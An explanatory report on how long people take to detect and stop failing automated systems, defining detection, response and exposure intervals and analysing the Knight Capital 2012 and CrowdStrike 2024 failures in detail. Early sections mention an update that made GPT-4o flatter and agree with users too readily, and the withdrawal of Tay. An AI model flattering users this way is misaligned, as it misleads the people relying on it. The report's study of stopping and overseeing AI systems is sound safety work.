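# How long it has taken to detect and stop failing AI and algorithmic systems

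## What is measured between a failure and its end

This report examines how long people take to stop an automated system after it goes wrong. It covers systems that act without a person approving each step: trading software, security programs that install their own updates, chatbots, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. After a bad failure, the operator or a regulator sometimes publishes an account with enough clock times to reconstruct the delay. The known delays run from under an hour to several weeks. A good account also shows how much of the delay passed before anyone noticed the failure, while the people in charge argued about what to do, and while they carried out the remedy, which might take a day.

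People who model the risks of AI want such figures because many of their arguments depend on a response window, the time people have to act before the damage becomes severe or irreversible. If a process can do lasting damage in an hour and operators usually need a day to notice trouble, a safeguard that relies on someone noticing offers very little protection.

### Five points and three intervals

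Suppose an online wine shop installs a new version of its pricing program at 02:00, when nobody is shopping, and the new version charges the price of one bottle for a case of twelve. The day then goes as follows.

| Point | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The faulty behaviour begins to affect the world | 09:00: the first customer buys a case for the price of a bottle |
| First signal | The earliest alert, complaint or observation that could have revealed the fault, whether or not anyone acted on it | 09:10: a customer writes to ask whether the price is right |
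| Recognition | People able to act understand that something is seriously wrong | 10:30: the duty engineer looks at the sales figures |
| Stop | The harmful behaviour ends | 10:50: the engineer has put the old version back |
| Recovery | Normal service returns, or staff have undone the harm as far as they can | 16:00: staff have dealt with the last mispriced order |

Detection time runs from onset to recognition, here 90 minutes. Response time runs from recognition to stop, here 20 minutes. Exposure time runs from onset to stop, so it is the sum of the other two. With $t_o$, $t_r$ and $t_s$ for the clock times of onset, recognition and stop,

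$$E = t_s - t_o = (t_r - t_o) + (t_s - t_r) = D + R,$$

which gives the shop 110 minutes.

None of these intervals starts or ends at the first signal, but the signal helps to explain the detection time. Of the shop's 90 minutes, 80 came after the customer's message. Better monitoring might have saved the first ten minutes, and reading the message when it arrived would have saved the rest. A first signal can also come before onset. One morning in 2012, the order-routing software of the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US securities regulator, the SEC, reports that automatic e-mails identifying the error began at about 8:01, before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

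Recognition is the least certain of the five points. Computers log when a file was released and when it was withdrawn, but not when someone with the authority to act understood the problem. That time usually comes from an account the operator wrote afterwards, when it had customers to reassure. Onset and stop can also be unclear, because companies often release an update to some users before others and withdraw it the same way. Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, a talk based on a public collection of almost 10,000 software incident reports, called durations "fuzzy on both ends" and asked who had decided when each incident started and ended, and whether a person or a program had recorded it.

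Response time also includes both the time taken to decide to stop a system and the time taken to carry out that decision. The two can be separated only if an account gives the date of the order to stop as well as the date the system stopped.

### Why published figures rarely compare

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how AI developers can restrict or withdraw models already in use, notes that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay in 16 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter and agree with users too readily, and puts the full rollback (the replacement of a faulty version by an earlier one) at around 24 hours. The two figures cover different periods, so they do not show that the companies were similarly fast. The figure for Tay is an exposure time, or slightly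 more than one if the bot behaved well at first. The figure for GPT-4o covers only the last part of the response time. OpenAI began releasing the update on a Thursday and started the rollback the following Monday, so the exposure time was about five days.

Operators often don't publish the time at which they recognized a failure. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the times of the release (04:09 UTC) and the reversal (05:27), but not when anyone understood what was happening. It is therefore unclear how much of the 78 minutes of exposure staff spent noticing the problem and how much they spent acting on it.

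Google's public incident reports have the same gap. For *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports*, Bunschoten (2025) collected 979 of them and could extract start and end times with a script. He had to infer the detection delay from the wording, such as a remark that staff had quickly rolled a change back, and he classed it as "low", "high" or "unknown" in the 258 reports that discussed a root cause. He also counts the delay from the event that introduced the fault, which is earlier than onset. For the wine shop, he would count from 02:00, seven hours before anybody paid a wrong price.

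Companies keep other figures secret for commercial reasons. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reported that incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services took an average of 1.12 "time units" to mitigate, compared with 0.65 for its other cloud services. The AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long, but nobody outside the company can convert these averages into hours.

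Missing times of recognition do not make an account useless, because the surrounding events usually confine recognition to some stretch of the clock. Statisticians call such a time interval-censored: they know that it fell between two other times, and no more. Say the wine shop's engineer never wrote down 10:30, but a routine check at 09:45 had found nothing odd and by 10:40 the engineer was already working on the fix. In general, if recognition fell between $a$ and $b$, then

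$$a - t_o \le D \le b - t_o, \qquad t_s - b \le R \le t_s - a.$$

The shop's detection time was therefore between 45 and 100 minutes, and its response time was between 10 and 65 minutes. The two must add up to the exposure time, which is still exactly 110 minutes, so the low ends of both ranges can't be combined to show that the operator was quick to notice and quick to act. The midpoint of either range would be a guess, though it could be mistaken for a measurement.

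OpenAI wrote that it finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, that staff monitored it for the next two days, and that the problem was clear "by Sunday". Detection therefore took between one day and a little over three. From CrowdStrike's published times, staff could have recognized the failure at any point in the 78 minutes, so the split between noticing and acting is unknown. The earliest published complaint gives only the latest possible time for the first signal, since an earlier complaint may be sitting unread in a support queue.

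### The usual measures of incident management

Companies that run online services have timed their own failures for years. The two best-known measures are mean time to detect (MTTD) and mean time to recover (MTTR), each an average over many incidents. Despite their names, they seldom match the intervals above. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, advises picking one meaning of the R in MTTR before measuring anything.

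Martin Check, a reliability manager at Microsoft's cloud division Azure, set out that division's definitions in O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running). Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, use a different set for the Microsoft systems that run language models for customers. The code-hosting company GitLab publishes its own rules in GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, and Dash0, a seller of monitoring software, explains yet another division of the timeline. Applied to the wine shop's morning, the definitions give these results:

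| Measure | Defined by | Clock starts | Clock stops | Wine shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | O'Reilly | Customers can first see the impact | An operator can see the incident | 10 minutes if support staff count as operators, otherwise 90 |
| Time to detect | Dash0 | Failure | First alert | No figure: no alert fired |
| Time to mitigate | Ranganathan and colleagues | Onset | Mitigation | 110 minutes |
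| Time to recovery | GitLab | Customer impact begins or, if nobody recorded that, staff declare an incident | Mitigation | 110 minutes, or 20 |
| Time to resolve | Dash0 | A person takes up the alert | Service returns to normal | 20 minutes, or 330 if the mispriced orders count |

One morning's failure thus yields a "time to recover" or "time to resolve" of 20, 110 or 330 minutes, all correctly calculated.

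Each measure leaves out something different. A time to detect that ends at an alert, or when an operator could have seen the problem, excludes the time before anyone read the alert. Azure counts that period separately, as the time to engage the appropriate engineer, and Check says it can be hard to determine even afterwards. The detection time used here therefore covers Azure's time to detect and usually some of its time to engage. Detection time also depends on how the first signal arrives. Azure's time to detect was ten times as long when customers found an outage as when monitoring did.

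GitLab's fallback rule has an awkward effect. Where nobody recorded when customers began to suffer, the clock starts when staff declare the incident, and by then somebody has recognised it. Most of the detection time disappears from the figure, and it disappears for the failures whose beginnings are least clear. (GitLab's "mean" is also a median over 30 days. That is probably an improvement, since, as Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, argued at Google, averages of this kind are a poor basis for judging trends.)

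Another interval runs from detection to diagnosis, or finding out why the system is failing. Ranganathan and colleagues call this interval TTE, although in the Azure scheme, from the same company, TTE stands for time to engage. An operator can often stop a system without a diagnosis, but Knight Capital's router stayed connected to the market while the firm's technology staff tried to identify the problem.

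Measures that end at mitigation can also understate how long a failure lasted, because a mitigation may only reduce the harm before the full stop. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions late on Sunday night and finished restoring the older model everywhere around Tuesday. Measuring to the Sunday change gives between three and four days, but the exposure time was about five. Some failures may also never trigger the usual measurements. Check remarks that impact on customers often begins when a service breaches its service-level agreement, the contract that sets how available and fast it must be. A behavioural regression, an update that makes a model behave worse while the service keeps running normally, need not breach any such agreement.

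### Ways of stopping a system

How long the response takes depends partly on which kind of stop the operator has prepared. The bluntest is to disconnect the system, by cutting a trading program off from the exchange, taking a chatbot offline or switching off the machines that run it. Disconnection works whatever the cause, so nobody has to wait for a diagnosis, but it requires a switch and someone with permission to use it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting its router when the router behaved abnormally.

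Disconnecting a system also stops whatever it was doing well. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will grow less willing to withdraw models as other businesses build products on them. Tay and Meta's language model Galactica, which lasted three days, were withdrawn before many others depended on them. Both were fairly easy cases, so they may not show how long it would take to withdraw a model that hospitals or power companies use.

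A rollback keeps the service running if a working earlier version exists and the operator can still reach the machines. CrowdStrike could restore the old file on its own servers in one step, which protected every computer that came online afterwards but did not revive those that had already crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of the Windows machines running its software were back online by 29 July, ten days after the rollback.

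A quicker but weaker remedy for chatbots is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model with each conversation. This requires no new training, but because the underlying model stays the same, the edit usually counts as a mitigation. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce the harm while engineers prepared the rollback. O'Brien and colleagues list many more partial measures, including blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs and limiting how far a model may act on its own.

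Stopping an agent from accepting new tasks doesn't end the ones already running. The operator has to find those and end them, or cut them off from the model or the network. Even then, the copied files and changed settings remain. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent check after each step whether it has just caused an incident, and makes the same distinction between stopping and recovery. In this system, "containment" halts the harmful effects and "recovery" returns the surroundings to a safe state, after which the agent abandons its original task.

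AIR acts without waiting for a person, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for failures that unfold too fast for people. A system that halts itself may do so before anyone has recognized the fault, and response time, as used here, then doesn't apply. The intervals therefore describe stops that people ordered.

### Which failures can be timed

The cases below are seven failures between 2012 and 2026. They involve Knight Capital, CrowdStrike, the chatbots Tay and Grok, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, and a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Each case meets three conditions. It has a primary account, from the operator or from an investigator with access to the operator's records. It has dates for at least two of the five points, the minimum for calculating an interval. The operator also had the power to stop the system. This last condition excludes models that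 anyone can download and run, because O'Brien and colleagues point out that restrictions on them are largely unenforceable.

Knight's router and CrowdStrike's update belong with the other cases, although neither failed because of anything a model had learned. They are included because people had the same task of noticing that fast software was doing harm and turning it off, and because precise times are available for both.

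The conditions also skew the sample. Operators rarely publish accounts of faults they caught within minutes, so the cases probably make people look slower than they are. Faults that nobody has noticed yet are also missing, and those have the longest detection times. Bunschoten raises a related concern that Google may have withheld embarrassing reports. Nobody can tell from published accounts which of these distortions is the largest.

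## Knight Capital, 2012: 45 minutes of unwanted trading

In 2012 Knight Capital, a broker in Jersey City, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, some for itself and some for customers. On the morning of 1 August, in the shortest of the seven failures, its order router traded more than 397 million shares while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, and within a week it had to give most of the company to a group of investors who rescued it.

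### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

The router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system, split them into smaller "child" orders, and sent those to the exchanges. An order for 1,000 shares might leave as ten orders for 100 shares each. Such a router has to count the shares bought, or it will keep buying after the customer has all 1,000.

The SEC traced the fault back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg's child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code without retesting Power Peg. From then on, the function would send child orders indefinitely if activated.

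Seven years later the New York Stock Exchange prepared to launch its Retail Liquidity Program, which would offer small investors better prices from 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new router code for the program, intending it to replace Power Peg. The new code identified orders for the program by a flag (a yes-or-no field in each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A server still running the old code would therefore start Power Peg when it received a flagged order. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

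When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending child orders for customers who already had their shares. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not send this information to the router. The 212 parent orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 19,000 trades per order. In 37 of those stocks, Knight did more than half of all the trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* that shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before.

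Knight checked orders for errors mostly before they reached the router. It did not compare the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it. The router's limit on prices did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212.

### The morning by the clock

| Point | Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | 1 August, about 8:01 | Automatic e-mails began to report an error in the router |
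| Onset | 9:30 | The market opened and the unwanted trading began |
| Recognition | Between 9:30 and about 9:35 | Senior staff saw positions building up, and the exchange telephoned |
| Stop | About 10:15 | The orders ceased |
| Recovery | 6 August, in part | Investors paid $400 million to keep the firm alive |

Pre-market customer orders for the same exchange program triggered the e-mails. Between 8:01 and 9:30, an internal system sent 97 of them to a group of employees. Each e-mail named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

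Evidence from outside Knight supports the start and stop times. The market-data company Nanex (2012) reported that its alarms went off for hundreds of stocks from 9:30. According to The Trade, the exchange later cancelled trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 in six stocks.

It is harder to say when Knight recognized the failure. The SEC found that senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up "at the opening of the market", but they may not have understood then that something was seriously wrong. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced) reports that some Knight employees and exchange officials noticed the erratic orders within minutes and sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), put the exchange's first call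 at about 9:35 and said that Knight's traders and supervisors then had trouble finding where in their systems the problem lay. Since they were already looking for the problem, about 9:35 is a reasonable estimate of the latest time at which Knight recognized the failure, although it rests on unnamed sources.

Based on those times, detection took zero to five minutes and response took 40 to 45, or about nine-tenths of the exposure time. Even if Knight's managers had not taken the warnings seriously until 9:45, response would still account for 30 of the 45 minutes. Detection would be the longer part only if they recognized the problem after 9:52.

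Knight took 134 minutes to stop the trading after the first signal of a problem at 8:01. The first 89 minutes passed before any unwanted trades, so a firm that had read and understood its e-mails could have avoided the exposure altogether. Knight was also slow to respond after the opening bell, but most of the total delay came from not noticing the problem.

Accounts differ on who stopped the trading. The SEC wrote that Knight stopped sending the orders. *The New York Times*, in *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* (2012), reported that the exchange shut down Knight's trading after about 45 minutes. The Journal's sources also said that the exchange called several times before deciding to shut the firm off. The stop time is the same in both versions. But if the exchange stopped the trading, the delay shows how long an outsider waited before stepping in, and Knight alone might have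 taken longer.

Exchange officials traced the trouble to Knight within minutes, but they waited to act because most of their measures applied to wild swings in price, and the problem first showed up in trading volume. The automatic halts for individual stocks also did not operate during the first 15 minutes of the trading day.

Most of the harm was permanent. The exchange cancelled trades only where the price had moved by 30% or more, so Knight had to sell nearly everything it had bought and buy back what it had sold. The 6 August rescue kept the firm in business but gave the investors majority ownership.

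### Why the router stayed connected

Securities professionals told Bloomberg News that a firm can usually disable a trading program instantly (*Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*). If that was true of Knight's router, Knight spent nearly all of the 40 minutes working out what was wrong and deciding what to do. David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that he would have been surprised if the problem had lasted even a minute or two.

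The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff through a serious incident. In particular, the technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight left the problem mainly to them, and they looked for the cause while the router kept trading. A technician who does not know whether disconnecting is allowed has a good reason to look for the fault first, since disconnecting the router would also stop customer orders that were going through correctly.

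The monitoring program, PMON, gave managers little help. It showed positions only after trades had taken place and could not block new orders. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits for each account, so the person watching had to know a limit to see that Knight had passed it. During heavy trading, including that morning, PMON fell behind and its figures became inaccurate.

The unwanted shares went into Knight's "33 Account", which temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that the system could not match to an unfilled customer order. Staff could see the account growing but could not quickly tell what the positions were or which program had produced them. Two people briefed on the matter told Bloomberg News that Knight's staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause.

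*The Knight Capital Disaster* describes that search in more detail, drawing on public sources and on insiders' stories at second or third hand. In this account, staff first suspected the firm's experimental trading strategies and switched them off. They left the retail program running because it had seemed to work properly for several days. They then used logs to trace the problem to the router. The account lists ten router servers where the SEC counted eight, so its details need caution, but the order in which staff suspected the systems is plausible because engineers tend to blame whatever looks least tested.

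At some point that morning, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Such a rollback is the standard remedy when trouble follows an update, but here it made things worse. Customers' orders still carried the reused flag, which started Power Peg in the old code, so the fault spread from one server to all eight. CrowdStrike's rollback in 2024 at least stopped the faulty file from spreading.

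Knight was capable of building an automatic stop. One of its trading groups already had one that shut down certain strategies when their profits or losses passed a limit. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks was still using test data from a weekend exercise to quote prices as trading began on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could also send faulty orders.

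### Hindsight in the SEC's findings

Many of these reasons are things Knight lacked, such as a procedure, an alert or a second reviewer. John Allspaw, who works in web operations, objected to this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, on the blog Kitchen Soap. The SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules, but engineers who want to learn from a failure need to know what staff saw and why their actions made sense to them at the time. A missing procedure does not explain what staff did without one. Readers also tend to judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended in a $460 million loss.

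Allspaw lists questions that the SEC left open: whether Knight's system had sent such e-mails on earlier days, whether the recipients trusted them, what the staff saw that suggested removing the new code, and whether they had seen similar symptoms before. The 97 e-mails may be less damning than they sound, because many engineers receive meaningless automatic messages all day, and the SEC did not report how many others reached the same inboxes. Knight also settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

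A commenter on the post, signing as JC, replied that hindsight had nothing to do with it, because the SEC had prescribed the necessary controls years in advance. The SEC's rule, adopted in November 2010, did require brokers to block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits before they reached the market. Allspaw answered that the rule requires "appropriate" limits, and that ten firms would define "appropriate" in ten different ways. JC seems right about prevention, since almost any limit would have caught an error of this size. Allspaw's objection is stronger when applied to Knight's response. Most engineers would try rolling back a new program if it seemed to fail within minutes, and nothing the SEC published shows that Knight's staff had reason to expect that doing so would make the problem worse.

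The objection does not change the 45 minutes of exposure or the 134 minutes from first signal to stop, because the times of the e-mails, the opening bell and the last orders do not depend on anyone's view of what Knight should have done. The division between detection and response is less certain. The SEC reported what senior staff could see on a screen but not how they interpreted it, so the division depends on newspaper accounts of telephone calls and messages. Allspaw's questions most weaken the claim that Knight had 89 minutes of usable warning, since these e-mails may have looked like all the others.

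### What the minutes cost

Knight first put its loss at $440 million and later, as Wagner reported, at $461.1 million. Averaged over the 45 minutes, either figure is about $10 million a minute. The actual rate during the trading was lower, because Knight lost part of the money afterwards, when it sold the unwanted shares at a discount.

A similar sum shows how little time people had to enforce Knight's own limits. The 33 Account had a gross position limit of $2 million, where "gross" means that shares bought and shares sold short (sold without owning them) both count towards the total. By the end Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. If those positions built up evenly over 2,700 seconds, then

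$$\frac{3.5 + 3.15\ \text{billion dollars}}{2{,}700\ \text{seconds}} \approx 2.46\ \text{million dollars per second},$$

and the account passed its limit after about 0.8 seconds. The calculation assumes that the account was empty at 9:30, that all the unwanted positions went into it, and that they grew at a steady rate.

The last assumption is wrong. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared trading on the exchange that morning with the average of the previous seven days. Volume in all stocks was 12% above the average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58 at about six times the usual level, then fell sharply and was nearly normal by 10:15. (The SEC gave no time for the rollback, so it is unclear whether the rollback caused the peak.)

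The volume figures allow a rough test of how much the slow start matters. The extra trading in the first minute was about a fiftieth of the extra trading at the peak, assuming a normal minute at the opening is at least as busy as one at 9:58. Even if Knight's positions had at first grown at only a fiftieth of their average rate, they would have passed the $2 million limit after about 40 seconds, before anyone could have telephoned. The final positions were more than 3,000 times the limit.

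Two and a half years earlier, the SEC had worked through a similar example in its proposal for the market access rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It imagined a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the problem took two minutes to detect, 120,000 orders worth $720 million would get through. That program is more than twice as fast as Knight's average. Knight's staff probably noticed the trouble almost as quickly as the SEC had imagined, but the trading went on for another 40 minutes.

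A faster response would still have greatly reduced the loss. If someone had disconnected the router at 9:40, five minutes after the exchange's call, Knight would have lost about $100 million at the average rate. That estimate is probably too high, because trading was still building up and smaller positions are easier to sell.

### The five-second pause of 2010

An automatic halt had already worked in another American market. On 6 May 2010, in the Flash Crash, share prices fell steeply and recovered within minutes. Staff of the SEC and of the CFTC, which regulates futures, published their investigation as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to the summary in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, between 2:32 and 2:45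 pm. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at CME, the exchange where E-Minis trade, paused trading in them for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed (quoted in Drum, 2010).

The pause did not depend on anyone recognising a failure, finding its cause or getting permission. According to CME Group (2010), it let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and the new orders led to the recovery. Knight's router added about $12 million to its unwanted positions every five seconds, on average.

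The same five-second pause would probably not have saved Knight. It worked in the futures market because other traders came back. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, more than five minutes after the pause, but did no further damage once they had returned. Knight's router would have resumed after five seconds with its count still missing. Knight needed a halt that lasted until a person lifted it. The halt also had to be triggered by the number of orders or the size of the positions, because the New York exchange's safeguards were based on prices. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an official advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short even for the futures market if major news broke.

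After Knight's loss, the industry discussed a "kill switch" that would let an exchange cut off a firm whose program had gone wrong. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, disliked the idea because the switch might stop all of a firm's trading when only one part was faulty. IEEE Spectrum's *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* called his position odd, since Knight had lacked an effective switch of its own and might have lost far less with one.

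## CrowdStrike, 2024: 78 minutes to withdraw an update, ten days to recover

Unlike Knight, which had no working switch, CrowdStrike could withdraw a faulty update from all its customers at once. On 19 July 2024, it withdrew one 78 minutes after releasing it. By then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, according to a Microsoft estimate in Tom's Guide's *CrowdStrike global Windows crash latest updates*. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres lost their systems.

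### The twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's main product is the Falcon sensor, a program that customers install on laptops, desktops and servers to detect and block attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch every other program and stop an attacker from switching it off. But a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas a fault in an ordinary application usually closes only that application.

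CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own computers, then to customers who had agreed to go early, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent information about new kinds of attack separately, in small "channel files" that the sensor read as data. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, testified that the company sent 10 to 12 of these updates a day, each to all customers in one session (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). Customers could not postpone these updates, and the company did not treat them as code because they contained only settings.

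The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a function to its sensor program for spotting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. The function's definition listed 21 fields that a detection rule could check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months. The rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The company's 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard in that field.

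On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the twenty-first field. A program called the Content Validator had checked both rules and passed them, because it was designed on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20. This is an out-of-bounds read, in which a program runs past the end of a list and treats whatever comes next in memory as another item. In the crash that CrowdStrike analysed, that item pointed to an invalid memory address, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read from it.

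The validator checked the file without running it. Loading the file on a single Windows computer with the current sensor would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

### What happened within the 78 minutes

| Point | Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike released the file and computers began to crash |
| First signal | Unpublished | Customers reported crashes |
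| Recognition | Unpublished, between 04:09 and 05:27 | Staff understood that the crashes were widespread |
| Stop | 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file on its servers |
| Recovery | 30 July, 00:00 | About 99% of Windows sensors were online |

The onset time may be slightly early, because a computer that had received the file crashed only when Windows next notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe. On a busy machine, that wait was probably short.

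CrowdStrike's preliminary review omitted the time when the company noticed the crashes, and the company does not appear to have published it since. Its 12-page root cause analysis does not include it either. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) states that the company "identified and fixed" the file after 78 minutes, but does not give separate times for identifying the problem and fixing it. Several members of Congress praised the company's speed at the hearing, but neither Meyers's testimony nor his later written answers include the time when the company noticed the crashes.

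Two early messages partly show how CrowdStrike spent the 78 minutes. The Stack quoted an advisory that customers had shared on Reddit, in which CrowdStrike acknowledged "widespread reports" of crashes, said it was investigating the cause and promised a technical alert shortly. Staff therefore knew about the crashes before they knew the cause, and spent at least part of the 78 minutes on diagnosis. CrowdStrike published the alert, *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), at 05:30, three minutes after it had replaced the file.

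Tom's Guide dates a support note to 1:20 am in New York, or 05:20 UTC, and reports that it announced the reversal. Either the time or the description must be wrong, because the reversal came seven minutes later. If CrowdStrike had at least acknowledged the problem by 05:20, then in minutes

$$0 \le D \le 71, \qquad 7 \le R \le 78.$$

The 78 minutes are therefore good evidence of how long the exposure lasted, but not of how quickly people notice a failure.

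It is also unclear how much a faster reversal would have helped, because CrowdStrike has not published how the number of crashed computers grew over the 78 minutes. The average was about 109,000 per minute, but computers that were already online probably received the file early, in which case halving the time would have spared fewer than half of the computers that crashed. The hour of the release probably mattered too, since it was early afternoon in eastern Australia, where companies first reported the trouble, but just after midnight in New York. Computers that were off until 05:27 were unaffected, so the same mistake during the American working day might have crashed many more.

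### Why the revert did not repair the machines

Replacing the file on CrowdStrike's servers left the faulty copies on customers' disks. CrowdStrike had designed the sensor to load early in Windows startup, before any malicious program could start. When an affected computer restarted, the sensor read the faulty file and crashed the computer again. The computer could get the corrected file only if it stayed up long enough to connect to the network and download it.

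Some computers managed to download the fix before crashing again. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart their machines and to use a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. Microsoft said customers had reported needing as many as 15 restarts.

On the remaining computers, someone had to start Windows in a restricted mode that did not load the sensor, delete the file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need the computer's own recovery key. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the repair required direct access to each machine and could not be done over the internet. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that he had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer.

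Recovery thus depended on the number of machines in a way that the stop did not. If $N$ computers each need $m$ minutes of a technician's time, and $k$ technicians work in parallel, the repairs take roughly

$$T \approx \frac{N m}{k}.$$

If each repair took ten minutes, an assumed but modest figure, fixing 8.5 million computers would take 1.4 million hours of work. After withdrawing the update at 05:27, CrowdStrike could do little to reduce the number of affected computers, so it tried to reduce the time each repair took. It offered a USB drive that removed the faulty file when a computer started from it, and on 22 July it introduced automated repairs. On 23 July it added the file to its list of known threats, so that a crashing computer with a good connection might recover without help.

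CrowdStrike's 99% figure dates from 15,591 minutes after the release, and

$$\frac{15{,}591}{78} \approx 200.$$

Recovery took about 200 times as long as the exposure, if the exposure ended when CrowdStrike replaced the file. But for customers whose computers kept crashing, the harm continued until someone repaired the computers.

The 99% figure needs some care because CrowdStrike counted all Windows sensors, not only those on computers that had crashed. On 24 July it had reported more than 97% online. If a tenth of its customers' machines had crashed, for example, the missing 3% would have been almost a third of the crashed machines. The company also notes that the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so at 99% the count could no longer distinguish a full recovery from one with some machines still down.

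Independent measurements suggest that many important systems recovered much sooner. Tully and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals' internet-facing systems for ransomware attacks when the outage began. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, affecting services such as patient records, medical images and fetal monitoring. About 58% of the services whose recovery they timed returned within six hours, and about 8% were out for more than 48 hours. In a separate set of scans covering 52 hospital organisations, the median outage was 5.1 hours, about four times the 78 minutes CrowdStrike took to withdraw the update.

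The scans ran every two and a half to three hours, so the durations are approximate. The scans also could not detect the desktop computers on the wards, which hospital staff may well have repaired after the servers. Even so, the durations do not fit well with Meyers's testimony that most of the recovery came after CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs, because most of the hospital services that the researchers timed were working again days before 22 July.

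### Releasing to a few machines first

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing channel files in stages, as it already did with the program itself. A file now goes first to the company's own computers, then to customers who have chosen early access, then to general release. Customers can delay the file on their most important machines or refuse it. Between stages, staff collect data on how the computers are behaving and withdraw the file if there is a problem.

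This reduces the damage even if people respond no faster. Suppose that stage $i$ begins $t_i$ minutes after the first release and covers a fraction $f_i$ of the $N$ machines, and that every machine in a stage crashes as soon as the stage begins. If staff halt the release after $E$ minutes, the number of crashed machines is

$$H = N \sum_{t_i < E} f_i.$$

The July 2024 update had only one stage. With $f_1 = 1$ and $t_1 = 0$, all $N$ machines crash whether staff take five minutes or five hours. If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines and the second had begun two hours later, withdrawing the update after 78 minutes would have limited the crashes to 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, and reduced the repairs in the same proportion. If the first stage had contained only CrowdStrike's own computers, no customer would have been affected.

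The disadvantage of a small first stage is that fewer customers can report a failure. A company that relies on widespread reports may take longer to notice 85,000 crashes than 8.5 million, so it has to use data collected between stages instead. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes an automated system that uses such data to guide each release.

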